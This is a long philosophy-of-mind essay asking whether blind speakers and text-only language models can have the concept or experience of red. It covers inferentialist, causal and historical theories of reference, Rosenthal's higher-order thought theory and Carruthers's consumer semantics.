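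They also explain why text could teach such connections. People used their concepts to write the text, so a learner may be able to infer those concepts from it, as a physicist can work out a theory of gravity from the moon's movements.

But "red" isn't much like "postage stamp", because people can make almost anything a stamp by using it as one, and they can't make a thing red that way. Piantadosi and Hill allow for this difference by treating reference as a part of a concept's role that matters only for some concepts. They also grant that the octopus lacks other parts, such as what a coconut looks like. On their view, the model has some of the meaning of "red" and would gain more if it had senses.

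Coelho Mollo and Millière object that a network of connections doesn't determine what it is about. Indefinitely many networks are coherent, and a network can be matched with many different things in the world. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) suggests that models may satisfy a structural condition on representing colors, because their color representations are arranged like the colors themselves. Even if they do, the red-green swap showed that such an arrangement does little to determine which color each representation stands for unless it is very detailed. Something else has to connect the network with colors.

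### Words with a history

Mandelkern and Linzen take this connection to be the history of the words. They imagine ants whose trail in the sand happens to look like the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete." The trail isn't about anyone. But suppose a student called Luke reads the same sentence in a very short article and sends it in a text message. The sentence is false, since Gödel proved this, and Luke knows nothing else about Peano. His message is still about Peano, because he belongs to a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano.

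Language models learn from words that speakers' past use has already connected to things in the world. If a model belongs to our linguistic community, its "red" refers to red, even if it has never had contact with red things.

History also rules out the red-green swap. In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, Chalmers (2024) imagines physically identical thinkers on Earth and Twin Earth who communicate only by text, and says they would refer to different liquids by "water". Likewise, two identical models could take the place of the blind duplicates whose neighbors use "red" for different colors. Both models would output "Blood is red", and both sentences would be true but about different colors.

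Mandelkern and Linzen don't claim to have shown that models belong to our community. The most serious doubt is whether models have the necessary intentions. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, point out that Saul Kripke, one of the founders of this view of reference, required a speaker who borrows a word's reference to have a *deferential intention*, which is an intention to use the word as others do. They argue that models have no such intentions, so their outputs have no literal meaning.

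Mandelkern and Linzen agree that referring may require some intention, but only a modest one. A child can use "Peano" to refer to Peano without ever thinking about linguistic communities. It is enough that she somehow represents herself as a member of one and intends to use the name as its members do. They leave open whether a model can do this, and they warn against asking more of models than of children.

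Other writers have tried to avoid the problem. According to *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026), Koch argued in 2025 that a model's proper names and some of its other terms inherit their reference from the training data through a mechanism that preserves it. Mandelkern and Linzen also cite *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024), which argues that models are not members of our community but that their words still refer, because the models are sensitive to whether their data are intelligible.

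The word "red" in a library book refers to red because of the people who wrote and printed the book. If the model's output gets its meaning in the same way, "Stop signs are red" is about red, but the model no more has the concept of red than the library does. The word's history may therefore determine what it refers to but leave open whether the model thinks about red.

Chalmers argues that thinking doesn't require senses, since it seems possible for a being without any senses to think about arithmetic or wonder whether other thinkers exist. If such a being could also read and write, it could learn about Barack Obama from text and think about him. It could also use "red" knowledgeably, but only with the partial understanding that Mary has in her black-and-white room. Chalmers concludes that language models' lack of senses is not a good reason to deny that they think, though he doesn't claim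 that they do.

### Making an inference or producing the right text

A text-only model is in some ways the opposite of Brandom's parrot, which responds to red things but can't reason about them. The model can't see anything, but it can go from "The sign is red" to "The sign is not green" and from "It's scarlet" to "It's red". This seems to be what an inferentialist requires for having the concept of red, provided the model is making inferences and not producing text that only looks like them.

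Philosophers were interested in this possibility before today's models existed. In the doctoral thesis *Inferential Role Semantics for Natural Language*, Blouw (2017) trained a neural network on pairs of premises and conclusions, then used it to generate conclusions from sentences that weren't in its training data. Blouw argued that the network was a small step toward capturing what the sentences mean. Brandom was the thesis's external examiner.

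For an inferentialist like Harman, the question is partly empirical because it concerns how thinking actually works. A researcher could tell a model that a country has repainted all its stop signs blue, then ask whether the signs match a fire engine or stand out against the sky. If the model changes all the answers that depend on the color and no others, it is using the color as a premise. The researcher could also alter the internal state that seems to represent the signs' color and see whether the same answers change. If they do, nothing seems to be missing from the inference itself, although Harman also counted perception and action as parts of a concept's role.

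Brandom's version also requires speakers to commit themselves to what they assert. If someone asserts that a sign is red, others may ask for her reasons, hold her to the consequences and expect her to take the claim back if it turns out to be false, and she treats their assertions the same way. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) argues that models only generate possible moves in this game of giving and asking for reasons, and that humans decide whether the moves are correct. *Commentary on LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons* similarly calls a model's outputs simulations of assertion.

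Muhammad (2026), in *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, tried to test this on one answer from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet about whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends. Muhammad first pressed the model to use more moral language, then told it to assume a finding that conflicted with one of its optimistic premises. The model remained coherent and could discuss revising its view, but it didn't clearly take back its earlier claims. This is only one answer, on a subject far from color, and people often avoid admitting they were wrong too.

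A model can write "I was wrong, the sign is blue" and then make the same mistake with the next user if its parameters stay the same and it has no record of the conversation. We would soon stop trusting a person who did this. A memory would solve that problem, but it wouldn't settle whether the model is responsible for what it outputs or whether only the company and the user are. On Brandom's theory, whether the model means red by "red" depends partly on the answer.

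*Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) suggests that text-only models may fit hyper-inferentialism but not strong inferentialism, because they make no moves from perception to language. This follows if each speaker must make these moves herself. If speakers can rely on other people's moves, as seemed more plausible for the blind speaker, then a model could too, but only if it participates in the practice. So on both Brandom's theory and Mandelkern and Linzen's, whether a model means red by "red" depends on whether it belongs to a community, though Brandom requires much more of the community's members.

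### The model and the blind speaker

A speaker blind from birth and a text-only model both learn about red from people who can see. The blind speaker can also perceive other properties, act on things, and be corrected by people who expect her to remember.

A blind speaker's other senses matter most if meaning depends on inference alone. Her belief that tomatoes are red helps rule out the interpretation that her "red" means green, because she knows tomatoes by touch and taste. A text-only model has no senses to connect its word "tomato" to tomatoes, so if we reinterpret its "red" as green, we can also reinterpret its "tomato" as cucumber, and so on through its vocabulary. Theories that appeal to the history of words can rule out these reinterpretations for both speakers, so her other senses matter less under those theories.

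She can also act on her beliefs about color, and if she is wrong about a shirt's color, she goes out in the wrong shirt. Cojocariu thinks this sort of practical success gives a state its function. A text-only model can ask questions, but it can't handle objects such as shirts.

Finally, people correct both the blind woman and the model. A friend tells her that the shirt is green, and raters mark down the model's false answers. But she can ask how the friend knows, get a second opinion and hold him to what he said. The model can produce the same questions, though on Brandom's view it counts as asking them only if it can also be held to its answers.

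The table shows which of these differences matter to whether a speaker has the concept of red. The last two rows are instead about whether her word or mental state represents red.

| Theory | Perceiving other properties | Acting on things | Correction by others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simonelli's hyper-inferentialism | No | No | Yes, if inference requires commitments |
| Brandom's inferentialism | Yes | Yes | Yes |
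| Harman's inferentialism | Yes | Yes | No |
| Dretske | Only as a way to receive information | No | Yes, during learning |
| Fodor | Only as a way to maintain the link | Only as a way to maintain the link | No |
| Coelho Mollo and Millière | No | No | Yes, during training |
| Mandelkern and Linzen | No | No | Only as a sign of belonging to the community |

On Peacocke's and Campbell's accounts, none of these differences between the blind speaker and the model gives her the ordinary concept of red, because both lack visual experience.

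Mandelkern and Linzen describe a case between a blind speaker and a text-only model. Izzy has spent his whole life in a sensory deprivation chamber. His only contact with the world is a screen that shows him text and responds to his brainwaves, and he gradually learns to send messages such as "Get me out of here!" They expect most people to say that he has joined our linguistic community and that his words refer to things outside the chamber. If his words do refer to these things, a blind woman doesn't need hearing or touch to refer to red with the word "red".

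But Izzy isn't much evidence that a model's words refer. We readily assume that he wants to get out and intends to say so, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that models have these kinds of states. He is also an unrealistic case, since Chalmers thinks a human born with no working senses would very probably never learn to think.

A text-only model can also output sentences about seeing, such as "I can see that the sign is red." If Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right, the model's sentence means nothing. If its words keep their ordinary reference and "I" refers to the model, the sentence is false, because the model can't see the sign. A blind woman who typed the same sentence as a joke would know that it was false of her, and knowing this requires a concept of seeing as well as a concept of red.

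## What Rosenthal's theory requires of a concept of seeing red

Suppose the blind woman who typed "I can see that the sign is red" wasn't joking. Although her eyes have never worked, she suddenly thinks, without reasoning her way to it, that she is seeing red. According to David Rosenthal's higher-order thought theory, it would then seem to her that she was seeing red, and that would be enough for a conscious experience of red. So if reasoning well about colors is enough to give her the concepts in this thought, it might also bring her close to having the experience.

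### The right kind of thought

A woman who wonders whether she is seeing red isn't thereby aware of seeing it. Rosenthal therefore requires the higher-order thought to be *assertoric*, meaning that she takes it to be true. She must also be having the thought, not just be disposed to have it, and it must be about the state she herself is in now.

The thought must also not seem to her to come from an inference. Rosenthal and the philosopher Josh Weisberg explain that an inference may have produced it, as long as she isn't aware of this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a man who unconsciously notices the spring in his step and unconsciously infers that he is cheerful. Rosenthal accepts that the man's cheerfulness is then conscious, though other higher-order theorists could disagree.

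The concepts in the thought affect how detailed the experience is. A woman looking at a tomato may be aware of seeing red or of seeing a particular shade of red. As evidence, Rosenthal notes that people who learn words for the tastes of wines begin to notice differences they had missed. Critics reply that a word like "oaky" describes the wine, not the experience of tasting it.

Joseph Levine and Karen Neander asked what happens when the higher-order thought is wrong. Suppose a man is in the visual state that red things normally cause, but his higher-order thought is that he is seeing green. Rosenthal and Weisberg answer that for him it is like seeing green. On their view, consciousness depends on how our mental states appear to us, and only the higher-order thought determines how they appear. The difference between a conscious experience of red and one of green then depends entirely on the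 content of the higher-order thoughts.

### Mental red

The visual state that the thought is about has properties of its own, which Rosenthal calls *mental qualities*. In *Perception, Qualities, and Concepts*, Berger and Rosenthal (2025) define them by what they enable a perceiver to do. Mental red is the property of visual states that lets us tell red things from things of other colors, and it is distinct from the red of the tomato.

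We can start with what someone can tell apart to work out which mental qualities she has. Suppose she can only just distinguish each paint sample in a series from the next, and there are 10 steps from a certain red to a certain orange but 30 from the same red to a certain green. By counting the steps between many pairs of colors, we can map the colors as she distinguishes them. This map is her *quality space* for color, and its dimensions are hue, saturation and brightness.

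She couldn't distinguish the samples if they all put her in the same state, so her visual states must differ at least as finely as the samples do. Rosenthal infers a second space, made up of mental colors, that matches the first. Mental red is the quality whose place in the second space corresponds to red's place in the first.

In *Rosenthal's Representationalism*, Berger and Brown use this matching to say what perceptual states represent. A perceptual state represents a color if and only if its place in the space of mental colors corresponds to that color's place in the space of perceptible colors. Surfaces that reflect light differently but look the same share one place in the space of perceptible colors, so one mental quality represents them all.

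If only its place in the color space determined which quality a mental quality is, we might worry that mental red and mental green could be swapped. Berger and Rosenthal reply that any swap would be detectable, because mental qualities are whatever explains the differences people can detect. This reply requires the color space to be asymmetrical, and it is only slightly so, in that the best reds are a little darker than the best greens. Berger and Rosenthal also say that a mental quality is determined by the stimulus it enables us to discriminate. That ties mental red directly to red things, much as a causal theorist would, even if the color space were perfectly symmetrical.

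Since this definition doesn't mention consciousness, mental red can occur unconsciously. Berger and Rosenthal cite an experiment in which a color that people didn't consciously see affected their response to a later color only if the two surfaces matched. In *Rosenthal on Mental Qualities*, Byrne doubts that such experiments show unconscious perception, since the unseen color may only have made later processing easier without anyone perceiving it.

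Byrne goes further and argues that there are no mental qualities. Rosenthal thinks "red" has one meaning for tomatoes and another for experiences. Byrne objects that we can say an afterimage is exactly the same shade of red as a tomato. If the word had two meanings, this should sound as strange as saying that you and a low-carb diet are both healthy. And if we have no word for mental red, it is hard to believe that we think about it every time we consciously see a tomato.

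Berger and Brown suggest a less demanding version of the thought, roughly that one is aware of red in a distinctively visual way. Thinking this requires only the ordinary concept of red and a concept of seeing as a state of mind, and a woman blind from birth might have both.

### Shades without names

People can tell apart far more shades than they have names for, so it isn't obvious how a thought could capture the exact shade someone experiences. Berger and Rosenthal answer that we can use *comparative concepts*, such as "darker than", "closer to orange" and "close to the color of a ripe tomato".

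Suppose someone can distinguish a million shades. If each comparison ruled out half the remaining shades, 20 comparisons would be enough to identify any one of them, since 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million. But a thought containing that many comparisons would be complicated. The *Stanford Encyclopedia* describes a related worry about how many thoughts someone would need when looking at a city from a high window. Rosenthal and Weisberg reply that people overestimate how much detail they consciously see away from the center of their vision, so they need fewer thoughts than it seems.

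It doesn't feel as though we compare shades when we look at them, but Rosenthal and Weisberg think this is poor evidence that we don't, because the thoughts in question are usually unconscious.

The studies of color similarity suggest that people born blind can also master comparative concepts. If a sighted woman thinks of a shade as a red slightly darker than a tomato and closer to orange, a well-informed blind woman can apparently think of it in the same terms.

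### Two ways of representing red

A mental quality and a concept can both represent red, but they do so differently. As Berger and Brown explain, mental red can represent red when nothing red is there, but it can't represent red as *absent*. It also can't combine with other mental qualities to form a thought, and nothing follows from it. By contrast, a person can deny or doubt the thought that the cup is red, or infer from it that the cup isn't green.

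Berger and Rosenthal think visual states and thoughts interact through *quasi-inferential* connections. A visual state with mental red disposes a person to think that something red is present, and if the state also has the right shape, she may think that there's a tomato. This is like an inference in that what the visual state represents affects which thought results, but it isn't a real inference because the visual state contains no concepts. These connections resemble Sellars's language-entry moves, except that they lead to thoughts.

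A person might have either kind of representation without the other. Block points out that infants can distinguish colors but fail to keep track of hidden objects by their colors, and that children under three have trouble learning color words. He concludes that infants perceive color without color concepts. Berger and Rosenthal agree that distinguishing colors requires only mental qualities, though they suspect that limited attention may explain the infants' failure to track the objects. A color scientist blind from birth would have color concepts but no mental colors.

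So the theory has an account of what gives mental qualities their content, but it needs a separate one for concepts. Berger and Rosenthal deliberately stay neutral about what it takes to possess a concept, and they say that their view of perception is compatible with almost all current theories of conceptual content.

Berger and Rosenthal do mention the view that being able to infer one thought from another is enough for having concepts, and they use it to answer people who doubt that infants and animals have any. But this view doesn't determine which concepts a creature has. A bird that draws inferences about seeds might have no concept of red. Peacocke, whom they cite for the view, requires visual experience for the ordinary concept of red. To credit the blind scientist with the concept of seeing red, an inferentialist needs the stronger claim that mastering the inferences about seeing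 red is enough for having that concept.

### Thoughts about states that don't exist

Some dental patients feel pain during drilling even though an anesthetic has numbed the nerve. *Higher-Order Thought and the Problem of Radical Confabulation* (Lane and Liang, 2008) describes Rosenthal's explanation that the patient feels the drill's vibration and fear, which the higher-order thought misrepresents as pain. The patient stops feeling pain after learning about the anesthetic.

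The patient is at least in some relevant first-order state, but Rosenthal holds that a higher-order thought can also be *targetless*, meaning that the state it is about doesn't exist. He thinks someone with a suitable thought that she is seeing red has the same experience whether she is in a visual state with mental red, in a different visual state, or in none.

Block argued in 2011 that this makes the theory incoherent. Gottlieb (2020) explains that Block directed his argument at "ambitious" higher-order theories like Rosenthal's, which try to explain what experience is like. A "modest" theory tries to explain only some other kind of consciousness. Applied to the blind woman, the argument runs roughly as follows:

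1. She has a suitable thought that she is seeing red, so she has a conscious experience.
2. If she has a conscious experience, she is in a conscious state.
3. A state is conscious only if the person has a higher-order thought about it.
4. The visual state she thinks she is in doesn't exist, and she has no thought about her higher-order thought.
5. So she isn't in a conscious state, which contradicts the first two steps.

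The third step is the transitivity principle, which Rosenthal himself accepts.

Rosenthal replies that the conscious state is the one she seems to be in, and that this state may be merely notional, like the object of a hallucination. Critics find it odd to call a nonexistent state conscious. Berger avoids this by saying that, strictly speaking, people, not states, are conscious. On his view, she can have a conscious experience without being in any conscious state, so the second step is false.

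Richard Brown says instead that the higher-order thought is itself the conscious experience, so he rejects the third step as Block understands it. According to Berger and Brown, the transitivity principle requires only that the subject be suitably aware of herself as being in some mental state, and leaves open which item is conscious.

Weisberg (2011) readily accepts Block's charge that he abuses the phrase "what it is like". He argues that what an experience is like *for* someone concerns how her own mental life appears to her, and that a higher-order thought can explain this. Byrne, following Daniel Stoljar, replies that "for" doesn't imply any such awareness. When we ask what leaving the European Union will be like for the United Kingdom, we aren't asking what the country will be aware of.

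These replies may save the theory from contradiction, but they all allow the blind woman to have a conscious experience of red without being in a visual state.

In a later reply, Rosenthal points out that his theory doesn't predict that targetless thoughts ever occur, so its defenders could stipulate that they don't. But a stipulation wouldn't explain what prevents them. He also thinks there is good evidence that people misrepresent their mental states. In experiments on *change blindness*, people fail to notice a large change in an object. It may seem to them that they still see the old feature when their visual systems have already registered the new one. Rosenthal regards a targetless thought as an extreme case of this kind of misrepresentation. But the people in these experiments could all see, so the results don't show that a thought can produce visual experience by itself.

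Lane and Liang object that Rosenthal's examples mostly involve real first-order states. They add that a theory on which the higher-order thought alone is enough for a conscious experience is hard to test, because it doesn't predict when targetless experiences will occur.

### Her own experiences or other people's?

A causal theory might seem to imply that the blind woman can't have the thought. If a concept is about seeing red only because it is lawfully connected with seeing red, perhaps someone who has never seen red can't have that concept.

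But the connection doesn't have to hold every time someone uses the concept. A sighted man can mistake a white wall in red light for a red one, and a fever might similarly make him think that he is seeing red when he isn't. Any causal theory that allows for error therefore also seems to allow for targetless thoughts.

The blind woman's case depends on whose experiences count. If testimony can maintain the connection, as Fodor's theory seems to allow, her friends' experiences should be enough.

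Requiring her own experiences would also be awkward, because she can surely think that Tom is seeing red and, if concepts recombine freely, as Evans thought, she can also think that *she* is seeing red. A man can likewise have the concept of pregnancy entirely through other people, and if he became deluded, he could think that he was pregnant, but his thought wouldn't make him pregnant. The blind woman's thought seems more troubling only because Rosenthal's theory says that thinking one is seeing red can be enough for an experience of seeing red. So the trouble seems to come from that claim and not from a lax theory of concepts.

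Rosenthal also has little basis for insisting that a person must have seen red to have the concept of seeing red. He and Berger reject the idea that we know about mental qualities mainly from our own conscious experience. They define mental red by its role in telling red things from others, and a blind scientist can understand this definition as well as a sighted scientist can.

A defender could point out that seeing red leads sighted people to think, without conscious inference, that they are seeing red, and that this has never happened to the blind woman. But if Brandom is right about the physicist and mu mesons, she has the concept and lacks only a way of applying it.

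The woman might instead have the concept but think of the experience in the wrong way. Berger and Brown say that thinking she is seeing red and thinking she is seeing crimson can give a person different experiences, even if both thoughts are about the same state. So a thought about "the state that tomatoes cause in sighted people" might not produce an ordinary experience of red. A theorist who says this must explain which ways of thinking do produce it.

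Perhaps the required concepts are the ones a person acquires by having seen red. This need not be circular, because Rosenthal thinks people can see red unconsciously, so a child's unconscious visual states could help give her the concept before she had any conscious experience of red. Berger and Brown think people probably learn concepts by using states with mental qualities to find their way around. But they don't say that each concept must come from the matching quality, and a blind child finds her way around by hearing and touch.

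Combined with a causal account of concepts, Rosenthal's theory also has the strange consequence that two people with identical brains could have different color experiences. The two blind women discussed earlier are exact duplicates, but their neighbors use "red" for different colors. If their concepts get their content from their neighbors, and the same kind of small stroke makes each of them think, "I am seeing red," then the first woman's thought is about seeing red and the second's is about seeing green. On Rosenthal's theory, the first would have an experience of red and the second an experience of green.

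Some philosophers, including Dretske, accept that what an experience is like can depend on things outside the head. Berger and Brown read Rosenthal as denying this. Their reason is that people with the same higher-order thoughts must have the same experiences. That reason isn't decisive, because a causal theorist can say that the two women's thoughts differ. If Berger and Brown are right about Rosenthal, his theory fits better with an account on which content depends only on what happens inside the thinker, such as the internal half of Block's account.

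### Four cases

On Rosenthal's theory, a person must have the concept of seeing red and a thought containing it in the required way to have an ordinary conscious experience of red. She usually also has a first-order state that the thought is about. A person can have some of these without the others.

| Case | Concept on an inferential theory | Concept on a causal theory | Thought in the required way | First-order state with mental red |
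|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sighted person | Yes | Yes | Often, when looking at red things | Yes, when looking at red things |
| Color scientist blind from birth | Yes, unless she must make entry moves herself | Only if other people's experiences count | Not normally | No |
| Person blinded as an adult | Yes | Yes | Sometimes, perhaps in dreams | Sometimes, perhaps in dreams |
| Text-only model | Only if it really draws inferences | Only if other people's experiences count, and perhaps not then | Unknown | No |

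A sighted person has the concept on either theory, but she doesn't always have the higher-order thought. If she stops at a red light on automatic pilot, like Armstrong's driver, she is probably in an unconscious state with mental red.

The scientist blind from birth has never distinguished colors by sight. According to Lane and Liang, Rosenthal's account of mental qualities requires a state to have played a role in perception before, even if it isn't playing one now. So there are no grounds for saying that any of her states has mental red.

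She also knows that she is blind, so she has no reason to think that she is seeing red. If a colleague told her that her brain activity looked just like a sighted person's response to red, she might conclude that she must be seeing red, but that thought wouldn't be suitable because it would come from a conscious inference. This explains why knowing a great deal about color doesn't give her color experiences, even if it gives her all the concepts.

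But Rosenthal's theory does not rule out her having a suitable thought. If she had the concept of red and a stroke or an electrode caused such a thought, the theory would imply that she had a conscious experience of red. She could even experience a particular shade if the thought contained the right comparisons.

The nearest real cases may be people who were born deaf, have schizophrenia and report hearing voices. Lane and Liang say that some of them describe a voice's loudness, pitch and accent. If we take these reports literally, people can have experiences in a sense they have never had, which would make the blind scientist's experience of red more plausible. But Lane and Liang warn that it isn't clear what these patients mean by the signs that researchers translate as "heard" and "voices". A patient might use them to describe the impression that another person is communicating with her.

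Lane and Liang think these cases count against Rosenthal even if the reports are accurate, because the patients hear voices without believing that they can hear. This objection seems weaker. In a familiar illusion, two lines can still seem to differ in length to a person who knows that they don't. An unconscious higher-order thought might likewise persist despite what a person consciously believes.

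On an inferential theory, a person blinded as an adult still has the concept of red because she reasons as she did before. On Dretske's theory, she keeps it because she learned it from red things, and her earlier experiences of red could have helped her learn the concept of seeing red too. Fodor's theory depends on present laws rather than history, but she may still be disposed to think that she is seeing red if she regains her sight.

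If a blind speaker's eyes are damaged but the visual parts of her brain are not, she may dream of a red tomato and be in a state with mental red as she dreams. Her higher-order thought then has a target, which it may lack if those parts of her brain are damaged.

This is why Anton's syndrome is a better test of Rosenthal's theory than the blind scientist. People with this condition have lost their sight through brain damage but insist that they can see, and may blame a dark room when they bump into things. Many seem only to have a false belief about their abilities, but some also have visual hallucinations. Lane and Liang say that most neurologists think the damaged areas are needed for visual imagery as well as for sight. If so, some of these patients may have vivid visual experiences with no visual state for their thoughts to be about. Nobody doubts that these patients have the concept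 of seeing red.

The evidence isn't conclusive, because the damage varies between patients. One of the patients Lane and Liang describe hallucinated during alcohol withdrawal, and some visual processing might have survived in his brain. The syndrome also raises a difficulty for Rosenthal. If a patient sincerely thinks, without apparent inference, that she is seeing a red chair, his theory implies that she has the experience, even if she seems to be making things up. Rosenthal could reply that her claims don't express the right kind of thought, but he would need a way to tell which claims do.

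On Rosenthal's theory, a text-only model has nothing like mental red, because mental colors must enable a perceiver to tell colored things apart, and the model's internal states for color words only help it to tell words or codes apart. Those states are arranged somewhat as colors are, but that arrangement does not show that the model has a quality space.

A language model might have the concept of seeing red if it really draws inferences about what people see, or if human writing connects its states with people's experiences. It is harder to say whether it could have the thought that Rosenthal's theory requires. When a user asks it to play a sighted character and it outputs "I see a red sign," it is not making an assertion, just as an actor is not when speaking a line. A researcher would have to find a state that the model treats as true of itself across many tasks, and not only when something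 in the prompt calls for it. The thought would also have to be about the model as distinct from other things, though Rosenthal requires only a very simple concept of oneself.

The requirement that the thought not seem to come from an inference does little to exclude language models. It excludes people who are aware of inferring that they are in some state. A model that isn't aware of any of its processing isn't aware of making an inference, so it meets the requirement automatically. If such a model somehow came to have an assertoric thought that it was seeing red, then on Rosenthal's theory it would have a conscious experience of red, although it had no eyes and no visual states. Many people would take this as a reason to reject the claim that a higher-order thought is enough for conscious experience.

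The *Stanford Encyclopedia* notes that a higher-order theorist can reject that claim and keep the rest of the theory. She could require a first-order perceptual state to cause the thought without any self-interpretation. This requirement would exclude the text-only model and the blind scientist on any theory of concepts. She would then have to say that a patient with Anton's syndrome who has no visual states left has no visual experience, however vividly he describes one. She would also still need a theory of concepts for the man who is in a state with mental red but thinks that he is seeing green. He meets the requirement because a real state causes his thought, but she must still explain what makes it a thought about green.

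## Carruthers's case for inferential role, and theories that need no color concept

A man whose visual state has mental red can think that he is seeing green only if his thought gets its content separately from that state. Some higher-order theorists have tried to rule out this mismatch by letting the visual state supply the red. Peter Carruthers used a form of inferential-role semantics to do this. Others propose that the higher-order state quotes the sensation of red, or points to it, so that nobody needs a concept of red to experience the color.

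### One perception, two contents

Rosenthal requires an actual thought about each conscious state. Carruthers, in *Dispositionalist higher-order thought theory (2)*, a 2000 book chapter, requires only that a perception be *available* to a system that can form such thoughts. On his account, vision delivers its results to a short-term memory store that several systems use. Some form beliefs about the world or plan actions. Another, the *mind-reading system*, forms beliefs about people's minds, including one's own. A perception in the store is conscious even while the mind-reading system is busy with something else.

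This makes rich experiences easier to explain. A woman looking down on a city doesn't need a thought about every roof and car, as long as she could think about her experience of any of them. She doesn't need comparative concepts to capture the exact shades either, because the perceptions in the store already represent them.

But if nobody ever has a thought about a perception, nothing has happened to it, and it is hard to see how it could have got its feel. Rosenthal objects that merely being disposed to have a thought doesn't make anyone aware of anything. Carruthers and Gennaro (2026), in their revised *Stanford Encyclopedia* entry, suggest the reply that we are in a sense aware that wild zebras don't wear overcoats, even if we have never thought about it. That seems right, but this awareness doesn't feel like anything, so it doesn't explain how availability could give a perception its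 feel.

Carruthers's own explanation relies on *consumer semantics*, the family of views on which a state's content depends partly on what the systems that use it can do with it. At first, a child's perception of a tomato represents only the tomato and its color. Then her mind-reading system becomes able to distinguish how things seem from how they are. Because this system can now use the perception, the perception represents both *red* and *seems red*. Carruthers identifies the second content with what it is like to see red.

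The perception has its second content all the time, not just when the child thinks about her experience. Carruthers compares it to a belief that the afternoon will be cold and wet. The believer's readiness to infer that it will be wet is part of what gives the belief that content, but the belief has the content even if she never draws the inference. If she does draw it, her belief explains why. Similarly, the fact that a tomato already seems red to someone can explain why she thinks "What a vivid experience!", even though her readiness to have such thoughts helps give the perception its second content.

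Many people will think that a state could have both contents without feeling like anything. Carruthers agrees that we can imagine this, but thinks it shows something only about our concepts. He describes a woman who has learned to sort newborn chicks into two kinds, A and B, by handling them. She doesn't know that the A chicks are male. She can imagine a world physically just like ours in which the A chicks are B chicks, but no such world is possible, because being an A is the same thing as being male. Likewise, we recognize our experiences without knowing what they consist in, so we can imagine the two contents without the feel even if the feel consists in having them.

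The mind-reading system gets its concept of seeming red from the ordinary concept of red. Someone who can recognize red things by sight, and who knows that appearances can mislead, judges that a thing seems red whenever she would judge it to be red. She also judges that it seems red when she holds back from calling it red because she distrusts the lighting, much as John did with the green-looking ties in Sellars's shop. Later she can drop the connection with red things, think simply of "this experience", and wonder whether other people have it when they look at tomatoes.

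### Why the causes of a perception aren't enough

If the content of a perception depended only on its causes, learning about appearances couldn't give it a second content, because tomatoes cause the child's perceptions in the same way before and after she learns. So Carruthers has to reject theories like Fodor's. In *Conscious experience versus conscious thought*, he notes that almost every other theory of content, including teleosemantics, is a kind of consumer semantics. He prefers inferential-role semantics, on which a use can affect content even if evolution didn't select for it.

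Carruthers counts only the *immediate* inferences that a system is ready to draw. Otherwise, he says, a perception could have the content "ripens in July" or "is Aunt Anne's favorite". This restriction is meant to avoid holism, and it helps his case only if the step from a perception of red to "seems red" is immediate. He thinks it is, because the mind-reading system can apply "seems red" directly to the perception.

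Carruthers also offers reasons for consumer semantics that don't depend on his theory of consciousness, one of which concerns how children come to understand seeing. According to the psychologists he cites, children between about 18 months and three years can follow a person's gaze and work out what she knows from what is in front of her. They don't yet understand that a thing can look different from how it is, or that someone can see some aspects of it and not others. Most children understand this by four, although some psychologists put it at two or earlier.

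Suppose a child uses a mental symbol to think that her father sees the dog. At two, according to Carruthers, her thought means roughly that her father is in visual contact with the dog. At four, it means that this contact has put him in a subjective state that represents only the dog's visible aspects. Carruthers says that the same sort of situation causes the thought at both ages, so the difference in meaning must come from the new inferences she can make at four.

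On the philosopher Andrew Woodfield's alternative reading of the same development, the symbol has its full adult meaning from the start, and the two-year-old just doesn't know much about seeing. She is like Putnam, who had the concept of an elm but a thin conception of elms.

A causal theorist can accept Woodfield's reading only if something connects the two-year-old's symbol with *seeing*, and not just with where people's eyes are pointing. People usually see what their eyes are pointing at, but her father might face a dog without noticing it. If she would still use the symbol then, and nobody could correct her, a causal theorist should say that it is about the direction of his eyes. But if she means to use the word "see" as her parents do and accepts their corrections, their use of the word may connect her symbol with seeing, just as a friend's reports connect a blind woman's "red" with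 red.

A causal theorist can answer Carruthers without Woodfield's reading. Psychologists detect the new understanding by finding situations in which four-year-olds and two-year-olds respond differently. If a four-year-old no longer uses her symbol in all the same situations, then its causes have changed along with her inferences, and a causal theory can also explain why its meaning changed. Carruthers's argument requires a case in which the inferences change but the causes don't, and it isn't clear that this is one.

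Carruthers has another objection to Woodfield's reading. Developmental psychologists, he says, look for laws about children's thoughts, and they treat two contents as different if different laws apply to them, even when both are about seeing. He also thinks that the properties that really exist are those a finished science would mention. So if psychology sorts contents by their roles, contents really depend on their roles.

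This gives psychologists a reason to study inferential roles, but it doesn't settle what a concept is. When psychologists say that a child's concept has changed, Ball and Shea would often say that her conception has changed. Suppose one two-year-old has the adult concept of seeing but doesn't know that appearances can mislead, and another has only a simpler concept. They could behave in exactly the same way, so psychologists could state their laws in terms of what children believe about seeing.

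### Retinas and inverting lenses

Carruthers also relies on the problem of whether a perception of a tomato is about the tomato's surface or the retina. He argues that it is about the surface because we use it to think about the surface and act on it, for example when we reach for the tomato.

This explains why the perception is about the surface, but not why it represents the surface as red rather than green. Carruthers says that an account of what gives a perception the content *red* will mention causation by redness, and he points out that long-armed versions of inferential-role semantics allow this. He also wants someone born with color-inverting corneas to be able to have the same content when looking at grass, so he identifies it as the content that red things *normally* cause. In practice, he uses inference to explain the "seems" in "seems red" and relies partly on causes to explain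 the "red".

Carruthers's best evidence that use affects content comes from lenses that turn the visual scene upside down. People who put them on move clumsily at first, but Carruthers reports that if they are free to move about, the scene eventually looks upright again. The lenses still send the same light to their eyes, but the systems that control action have learned to use the resulting states differently. The scene looks upright even when the wearer is sitting still and thinking about something else, which fits the idea that a readiness to act is enough to affect content.

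A Fodorian could answer that practice has changed the visual system, so that an object overhead now causes a different perceptual state than it did on the first day. Content would then still depend on causes. But wearers have to move about, which suggests that action at least helps to produce the change. The argument also requires that the scene really look upright, not just that people learn to cope with an inverted one.

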